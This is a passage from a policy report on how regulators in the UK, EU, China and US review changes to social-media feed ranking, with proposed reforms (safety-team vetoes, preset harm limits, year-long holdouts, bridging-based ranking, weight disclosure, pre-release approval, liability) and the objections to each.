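TikTok and YouTube also declined to make significant changes to their feeds for children, saying the feeds were already safe. Ofcom disagreed. In its research, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds had encountered harmful content in a four-week period, and 35% of those recalled encountering it while scrolling their feed. Ofcom said overall exposure had changed little since the duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. These figures depend on what children remember and consider harmful, but there is no sign that the first year of risk assessments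 made a large difference.

Ofcom said it was considering new inspection powers that would let it require an audit by an outside expert or remotely watch a company's algorithms at work. In July 2026 it opened an investigation into whether TikTok does enough to protect children from harmful content (Tate, 2026, *Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is investigating TikTok's child safety measures*).

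### China's filing and security assessment

China has had rules specifically for recommendation algorithms since March 2022. A company whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details of its algorithm with the authorities within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. If the registered details change, the company has ten working days to update them. The filing can come after launch, so it does not serve as a pre-launch review.

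Separate rules from 2018 require a security assessment of services with the power to influence opinion or mobilise people. The company can carry out the assessment itself, but must submit a report before it launches such a service, adds a relevant function, or uses new technology that greatly changes this power. A complete rebuild of a feed might require an assessment, but an ordinary adjustment of ranking weights probably would not.

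Some duties in the Chinese rules resemble those in EU law. Companies must regularly review their algorithms and must not design them to make users addicted. But the rules also require companies to promote "mainstream values", and the security assessment is largely about whether a company can control information the state considers harmful. A ranking change that helped people organise a peaceful protest could fail such an assessment. The rules are therefore a useful example of a filing procedure but a poor measure of harm. Fines under the algorithm rules are at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), although the authorities can also order a company to suspend updates to its content.

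### Who judges the trigger

In all three jurisdictions, the company is the first to judge whether a change is critical, significant or major. It also describes the change and usually writes the assessment. In the EU, as X's reports show, it may even decide which parts of its service to assess. (At Meta, decisions about products in the EU stay with its Irish headquarters, but they are still Meta's decisions.)

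If a company wrongly decides that a change is too minor to assess, regulators can correct the mistake only if they learn of the change. They learned of TikTok Lite and Grok's image editing because users noticed them. For a new ranking weight, they would depend on a whistleblower, an auditor who tests the ranking, or published code such as X's. Auditors could help most by requesting a list of all the year's ranking changes and testing a sample of those the company had left out as too minor, since a sample of assessed changes would miss any it had wrongly left out.

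A law could avoid the problem by covering every change, as the US privacy order against Facebook does, but reviewers then have to handle more than a thousand items a month. As a compromise, a regulator could set a numerical threshold, for example by requiring an assessment whenever a change alters more than a tenth of the posts that the average user sees first, which a company can calculate by offline evaluation. This threshold would miss a small change that mostly benefited hateful posts, so the regulator would need a second one for particular kinds of content.

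## Proposed reforms and the objections to them

Under current laws, companies mostly decide for themselves which ranking changes to assess. Some reformers want to change how companies make that decision, and others want outsiders to have a say in it. Few platforms have publicly tried any of these reforms on a feed, so most of the evidence for the reforms is indirect.

### Safety staff who can refuse a launch

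At Facebook, integrity staff could propose and advise, but policy staff and product managers could overrule them. Critics want a safety team that can block a ranking change and that reports to the chief executive or the board, not to the head of the product. This reform is meant for cases in which someone knew of a risk but was overruled. The Facebook employee who asked in 2020 for a firewall against policy staff wanted something similar.

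A team that takes the blame for every harm but gets no credit for useful launches has a reason to block too many of them. Its members' political views may also affect what they call harmful, which was Joel Kaplan's concern about Facebook's engineers. Allowing appeals to the chief executive would limit both problems. The chief executive could overrule the team, but only in a written decision that gives the estimated harm and the reasons, with a copy to the independent directors. Under this rule, Mark Zuckerberg could still have cut Sparing Sharing by 80%, but he would have had to give the directors his reasons in writing.

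A review team's veto has little effect if the company can disband the team, as Meta did with Responsible Innovation. The head of the team would therefore need protection against dismissal, similar to what Meta's privacy order gives the company's compliance officer. No platform has published results showing whether a team with these powers prevents more harm than one that only advises.

### Limits set in advance, and pay

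A simpler reform would make teams write down, before a test begins, the most they will let each harm rise. Otherwise a team can see a large gain in engagement and then decide that the measured harm is tolerable.

Limits on the harm a ranking change may cause work only for harms that a test can detect. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Participants said that ranking changes often alter how many users report a particular experience, such as bullying. Effects on broad outcomes such as well-being or polarisation are usually below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A limit on harm to well-being would therefore let almost every change through, while a limit on reported bullying could stop a bad one.

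Meta has run a survey of this kind, asking users which of a list of problems they had experienced in the past seven days. If 5% of users normally report bullying, a company would need about 120,000 responses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5.25%. That is practical for a very large platform, though not for every small change. The safety team should set the limit, since a product team could choose one so generous that no change would exceed it.

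The limits would have more force if pay and promotion depended on them. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute on behalf of sixteen experts, comes close to recommending this. It proposes that platforms disclose the measures they use to judge the teams that build recommender systems. Platforms track hundreds or thousands of measures, but a team usually has only a few targets in any quarter, and these may affect its members' pay. Disclosure would let outsiders see whether a company was rewarding its teams only for engagement.

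Teams can game whatever measure they are rewarded for improving. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a later industry workshop, in which a team finds that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60 days, so it sends everyone a notification every seventh day. Activity after 7 days rises, but it no longer predicts activity after 60 days. A safety measure could fail in the same way, and a company could also publish one set of targets while using another. Moehring and colleagues want auditors to check the targets. They also point out that regulators can survey users without any data from the platform, as those in Britain and Australia already do.

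Another problem is that a bonus tied to a rare harm would mostly reward luck, because one team's effect on that harm is often too small to measure. It would be fairer to judge a small team on whether it measured harm properly and respected the limits, and to tie only senior managers' pay to the company-wide result.

### Year-long holdouts with published results

Moehring and colleagues would also require every platform to start a new holdout each year. The company would keep a representative group of users on the current design for at least 12 months while everyone else received the year's changes. The holdout would include extra users from groups at particular risk, such as minors and the heaviest users. The company would then publish how the groups differed in retention, survey answers and measures of harm, but would not have to reveal any single change. The comparison is meant to catch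 harm that builds up slowly or in steps too small for any one test to detect.

There is good evidence that short tests can mislead companies about quality. Facebook once removed some quality terms, including its demotion of clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, with about 0.4% more post views, but after two years they were less active. Three weeks after YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, it had lost 0.5% of watch time, but after three months watch time exceeded the holdout group's.

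The 26 experts at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe largely agreed that short and long tests usually point in the same direction, and that published cases exaggerate the problem because reversals are more interesting. But they listed changes to quality signals, which matter most here, among the exceptions. They also reported that on social media, a ranking change's effect on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If half of the remaining effect then arrives each month, a two-week test captures only about 28% of the total.

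A company controls both sides of this comparison, so it can skew the result in its favour. If it stops retraining the models that serve the frozen group, that group's feed gets worse and the year's changes look like improvements. Moehring and colleagues therefore propose that an auditor examine both versions of the system. To notice this kind of neglect, the auditor would need more technical skill than auditors showed in the EU's first audits of recommender rules.

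Freezing a feed can also leave people without new protections, as happened to the users in TikTok's control group. *Better Feeds* allows a company to give both groups any change meant specifically to reduce immediate harm, as long as it does not increase engagement or revenue. This condition stops companies from disguising growth projects as safety work. But it would also deny the frozen group a real protection that happened to make people use the app more, so it would be better to drop the condition for protections against serious harm.

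### Ranking on quality and stated preference

The reforms described so far would leave engagement as the main goal of the ranking. Another approach is to give weight to other signals, and Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds. The first is a quality score, which rates a post regardless of who sees it, for example by how much it resembles clickbait. The second comes from surveys. The platform asks a small sample of viewers about a post, and a model predicts how everyone else would answer, just as it predicts likes.

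Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used models that predict people's survey answers. One reported that its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's real answers, which makes them weak evidence about any single post, though they can still help across millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of whether people would call a political post "worth your time", and misinformation received 12% fewer views.

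Companies have worried that they would lose users with this approach. In 2024 several platforms said privately that at least one of their survey models was linked to long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) has since provided some. It describes a model trained on viewers' answers about how well a video matched their interests. In tests with more than 10 million users, total engagement rose by 5.2% and low survey ratings fell by 6.84%. Retention also improved, but Meta did not say by how much.

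Other Meta researchers asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Retentive Relevance* (2026) that the answers predicted next-day return better than clicks, likes or other surveys did. Using the predictions in the ranking improved engagement, retention and content quality during a 14-day test.

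These results make it hard to argue that listening to users must reduce engagement, but they provide less evidence that it reduces harm. In the Reels tests, violations of Facebook's rules fell by only 0.34%. Someone who enjoys conspiracy videos can truthfully answer that the videos match their interests and that they will come back for more. Asking users whether they will return to the app is also close to just predicting engagement. To reduce harm, how the question is worded matters as much as whether platforms ask one.

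Platforms could also rank posts by approval from people who usually disagree with each other, which Ovadya and Thorburn call bridging-based ranking. In their simplest example, a post liked by both political sides goes above one that only the reader's own side likes. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe the largest test so far in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a browser extension to give 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some alternatives raised bridging posts, one of these also lowered toxic posts, and another added news from credible sources.

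Taken together, the alternative rankings reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. People spent 0.32 minutes a day more on X, but 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit. The phrase "without Sacrificing Engagement" in the paper's subtitle is therefore true only of X. People also reported more negative experiences, and the rankings had no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence. The main result is also fragile. Polarization was one of ten planned outcomes, the effect was only just significant, and 3,739 people answered the last survey. But the researchers could not change phone apps or give creators a reason to write differently, so a platform that adopted such a ranking might get a larger effect.

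Simply subtracting harm from the ranking objective may achieve nothing. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, prove this for a system that never recommends harmful items itself, although users can find them elsewhere. Let c be the chance that a user clicks a recommendation and h the chance that a user who doesn't click goes on to choose something harmful. The chance of harm is then (1 − c)h. If the company gives harm a penalty of λ, it maximises

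> c − λ(1 − c)h = (1 + λh)c − λh

If h is fixed, this expression is largest when c is largest, whatever the penalty, so a system with the penalty makes exactly the same recommendations as one that maximises clicks. But h may not be fixed, because what people watch can change what they look for next. For example, harmless diet videos might lead someone towards dangerous ones. When Chee and colleagues allowed for this in simulations with film data, their method outperformed simpler ones by up to 77%. Real platforms sometimes recommend harmful posts, and a penalty can help there, but it won't account for harm caused by changes in people's tastes.

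### Publishing weights and opening data to outsiders

Outsiders can't question a new ranking weight unless they know it exists. X publishes its weights, but most platforms list only the kinds of data they use. Moehring and colleagues want every platform to name all the inputs to its ranking and say which quarter of the range each weight falls into. They chose quarters because companies could claim that exact weights are trade secrets.

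Raw weights can also be misleading. A company that switched from measuring viewing time in minutes to seconds could divide the weight on viewing time by 60 without changing any feed. To correct for this, *Better Feeds* proposes that companies multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal across posts. X's weight for a report is 468 times its weight for a like. But if predicted likes had a standard deviation of 0.04 and predicted reports 0.0001, the adjusted weights would be 0.020 for likes and 0.023 for reports, giving them about the same influence.

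Reporting only which quarter a signal's weight falls in would miss many changes. If Facebook had halved the 30 points it gave a significant comment in 2018, comments would probably have stayed in the top quarter. A platform could reveal more by publishing the adjusted weights and the date of each change. This would help spammers somewhat, though publishers already work out what a feed rewards by watching which posts do well.

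Ranking weights alone don't show what people see. Researchers have lost much of their access to platform data because Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle, X began charging high prices for it and Reddit tightened its terms. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025) released "Better Access", a framework for restoring access to public posts. *Better Feeds* also recommends that platforms publish samples of their most widely seen public posts and of what appears in a typical session. Limiting the samples to public posts protects privacy, but they would contain few examples of rare harms. With hate speech at 0.02% of views, a sample of 10,000 views would contain about two examples.

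Independent inspectors could look further, because they can see private data and confidential code without publishing either. They could also read experiment records to find changes that the company never reviewed. Ofcom is already considering such powers. Inspectors who report to a regulator would be more useful than auditors the company chooses and pays, as long as the regulator can afford people who understand ranking.

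### Approval before release

The most demanding proposal is modelled on the regulation of medicines. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts that it is safe and effective. Tutt, in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), proposed a similar agency for complex and dangerous algorithms. For example, a company would have to prove that its self-driving car killed no more people per mile than ordinary cars, and the agency could approve the software for motorways only.

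Tutt was not writing mainly about social media feeds, and he wrote that software for predicting which films people want is "not necessarily dangerous" if it fails. Requiring approval before release would address a problem that the other reforms leave open, which is that a company can know a change is harmful and release it anyway. But nobody has tested this approach on a recommender, and feeds have no universally accepted measure of harm comparable to deaths per mile for cars.

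The number of changes is the obvious obstacle to having an agency approve each one. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. Even 10,000 is about 40 every working day. If an agency spent ten hours on each of 100,000 files, it would need nearly 600 full-time reviewers for one company. Many experiments don't involve ranking and many never lead to a release, but companies still change weights too often for approving each new one to be practical.

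Under tiered review, software would check minor ranking changes, the company's safety team would decide on larger ones, and the agency would review only the few that altered a feed most or affected a group at high risk. If the agency received 50 changes a year, it could spend 400 hours on each with about 12 reviewers.

Tutt also suggested tiers, but based them on how hard an algorithm is to predict and explain. That would be a poor guide for feeds, because giving comments more weight in the ranking is easy to explain but can do more harm than replacing a simple model with an obscure one.

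The FDA's ideas for regulating software that keeps changing could be adapted to ranking changes. Healthcare IT News' *FDA whitepaper floats ideas for new AI regulatory framework* describes a plan to let companies include expected modifications in their original application. A platform could likewise ask for approval of any comment weight between 10 and 20, listing the tests it would run and the results that would make it stop. The FDA also tried approving companies instead of products. The Niskanen Center (2018), a US think tank, explained that firms certified in advance would skip review for some medical software. For social media, that would mean trusting companies whose own reviews are the problem.

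Tiers give companies an incentive to split a large change into small ones. A company could raise the comment weight from 1 to 15 in fourteen steps, each below the threshold. The regulator can prevent this by comparing every change with the last ranking it reviewed, rather than with the version immediately before the change.

Marks argues in *Automating FDA Regulation* that the FDA's faster routes accept weaker evidence, such as early signs used in place of the outcome that matters, and rely on checks after release. A regulator that approved feed changes quickly would be similarly tempted to accept a week of survey answers as proof of long-term safety. It could make approval temporary and require the holdout results a year later.

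### Liability and the Algorithm Accountability Act

A government can let injured people sue afterwards instead of checking changes beforehand. U.S. Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced the *Algorithm Accountability Act* in November 2025 to allow such lawsuits. The bill would require social media platforms with at least a million registered users to take reasonable care in designing, testing and deploying personalised recommendation algorithms. The duty covers bodily injury and death that the company could reasonably have foreseen and that the algorithm at least partly caused. The bill exempts chronological feeds and the first results of a search.

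A platform that broke this duty would lose the protection of Section 230, and victims or their families could seek compensation and punitive damages. The bill would remove the defence that ended the Rohingya women's case against Meta, though it doesn't specify whether it applies to injuries abroad. It wouldn't cover election misinformation or polarisation unless someone was physically hurt.

The bill has not advanced far. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *Algorithm Accountability Act* still listed the Senate version as introduced. Representatives Mike Kennedy and April McClain Delaney introduced a House version three days after the Senate one, and PolicySoup's *Algorithm Accountability Act* showed it in committee in June. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. State legislatures have been busier. In 2023 and 2024, they considered more than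 75 bills on social media algorithms across 35 states, and over a dozen became law. The Knight-Georgetown Institute has turned *Better Feeds* into model clauses for legislators, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Modular Legislative Components to Help Spur Algorithmic Feeds that Put People First*.

Critics of liability fear that platforms will suppress lawful posts to avoid lawsuits. A jury would hear about one death and the posts that preceded it, but not about the people similar posts had helped. A cautious company might stop recommending anything about suicide, including advice from people who survived an attempt. The free-speech group FIRE notes that the senators previewed the bill while discussing political violence and "radicalization", a word people can easily apply to their opponents' opinions.

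The bill's sponsors included a clause against enforcement based on viewpoint, but it restricts only "the Commission", a government agency. Private plaintiffs would enforce the duty, so the clause offers little protection against a lawsuit over an unpopular opinion. The requirement of reasonable care is a better safeguard, because a company could defend itself by showing that it had measured the risk, set a limit and kept to it. The prospect of that defence would also give the company a reason to run a serious launch review.

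### Whether the state may review ranking

Any US law on ranking must comply with the First Amendment, which protects speech from government control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate and arrange posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards. The majority left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

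A company that ranks purely by predicted engagement might have less legal protection than one that also ranks by quality, because only the second clearly expresses a view about what is worth reading. A law might then apply to the feeds that reformers like least, but companies could avoid it by adding a few standards of their own.

Later rulings have been mixed. In August 2024 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit reasoned in *Anderson v. TikTok* that Section 230 doesn't protect recommendations if they are the platform's own speech, because it covers only other people's content. The Ninth Circuit still treats recommendations as publishing. Eight days after *Anderson*, it found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report how they handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. But in September 2025 it declined to block most of a California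 law that restricts personalised feeds for minors.

Approval before release is the reform most vulnerable to this objection, because a regulator that can refuse a ranking can also use that power to hide criticism of the government. The danger exists outside the United States too, as China's requirement to promote "mainstream values" shows. A regulator that checks only whether a company measured harm and followed its own limits has much less room to abuse its power. Moehring and colleagues wrote their main proposals on holdouts and disclosure with US law in mind, though they don't promise that courts would uphold them. They proposed a duty to publish measurements of harm to at-risk groups only for countries other than the United States.

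### Protecting research and the people who reveal it

A company that studies harm creates evidence against itself, and liability would give it more reason to avoid such studies. Meta surveyed minors about bad experiences such as hate speech and unwanted sexual advances, and the public learned the results only when states sued. Under the Algorithm Accountability Act, a plaintiff would have to show that the company could have foreseen the injury, and an internal study that predicted it would be ideal proof.

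Legislators could limit the use of platforms' safety research as evidence in lawsuits. US law already keeps certain hospital safety reports out of lawsuits so that staff will report mistakes. A similar rule could bar plaintiffs from using a platform's study of harm if the company sent it to a regulator promptly and acted on it. But a broad version would have kept many of the documents about Facebook from juries. The protection should therefore cover only the study, not the underlying data or an executive's decision to ignore the findings.

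Punishing companies for failing to study harms may work better. EU law already does this, and the American bill partly does, since its duty of care includes testing. An executive could then be liable for avoiding a study. A duty to measure the same few harms every year would also make a bad result less damaging to a company, since its competitors would have to produce results too.

Even a duty to do research won't reveal a study that a company has concealed. Most cases in which executives overruled a warning became public through leaks or lawsuits, so stronger whistleblower protection is one of the few reforms with a clear track record. Frances Haugen's complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission had to allege that Facebook misled investors. A new law could protect employees who tell a regulator that a ranking change is dangerous, whether or not any investor lost money.

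Leaks can expose users' private data and give a one-sided picture, and fear of them may lead staff to write less down. A confidential route to a regulator reduces the risk to users' privacy and lets officials request the rest of the file before they draw conclusions. Requiring written reasons for overruling the safety team would help keep decisions on record.

| Kind of failure | Proposals that address it most directly |
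|---|---|
| Executives overrule a warning | Safety team with a veto; liability; whistleblower protection |
| Nobody reviews a change | Tiered review; inspection; dated disclosure of weights |
| The test doesn't measure the harm | Limits set in advance; duty to study harm; researcher access |
| Harm builds up slowly or in small steps | Year-long holdouts |
| Teams gain only from engagement | Pay tied to safety; disclosure of team targets |
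| The ranking itself rewards harmful posts | Quality scores, surveys and bridging |
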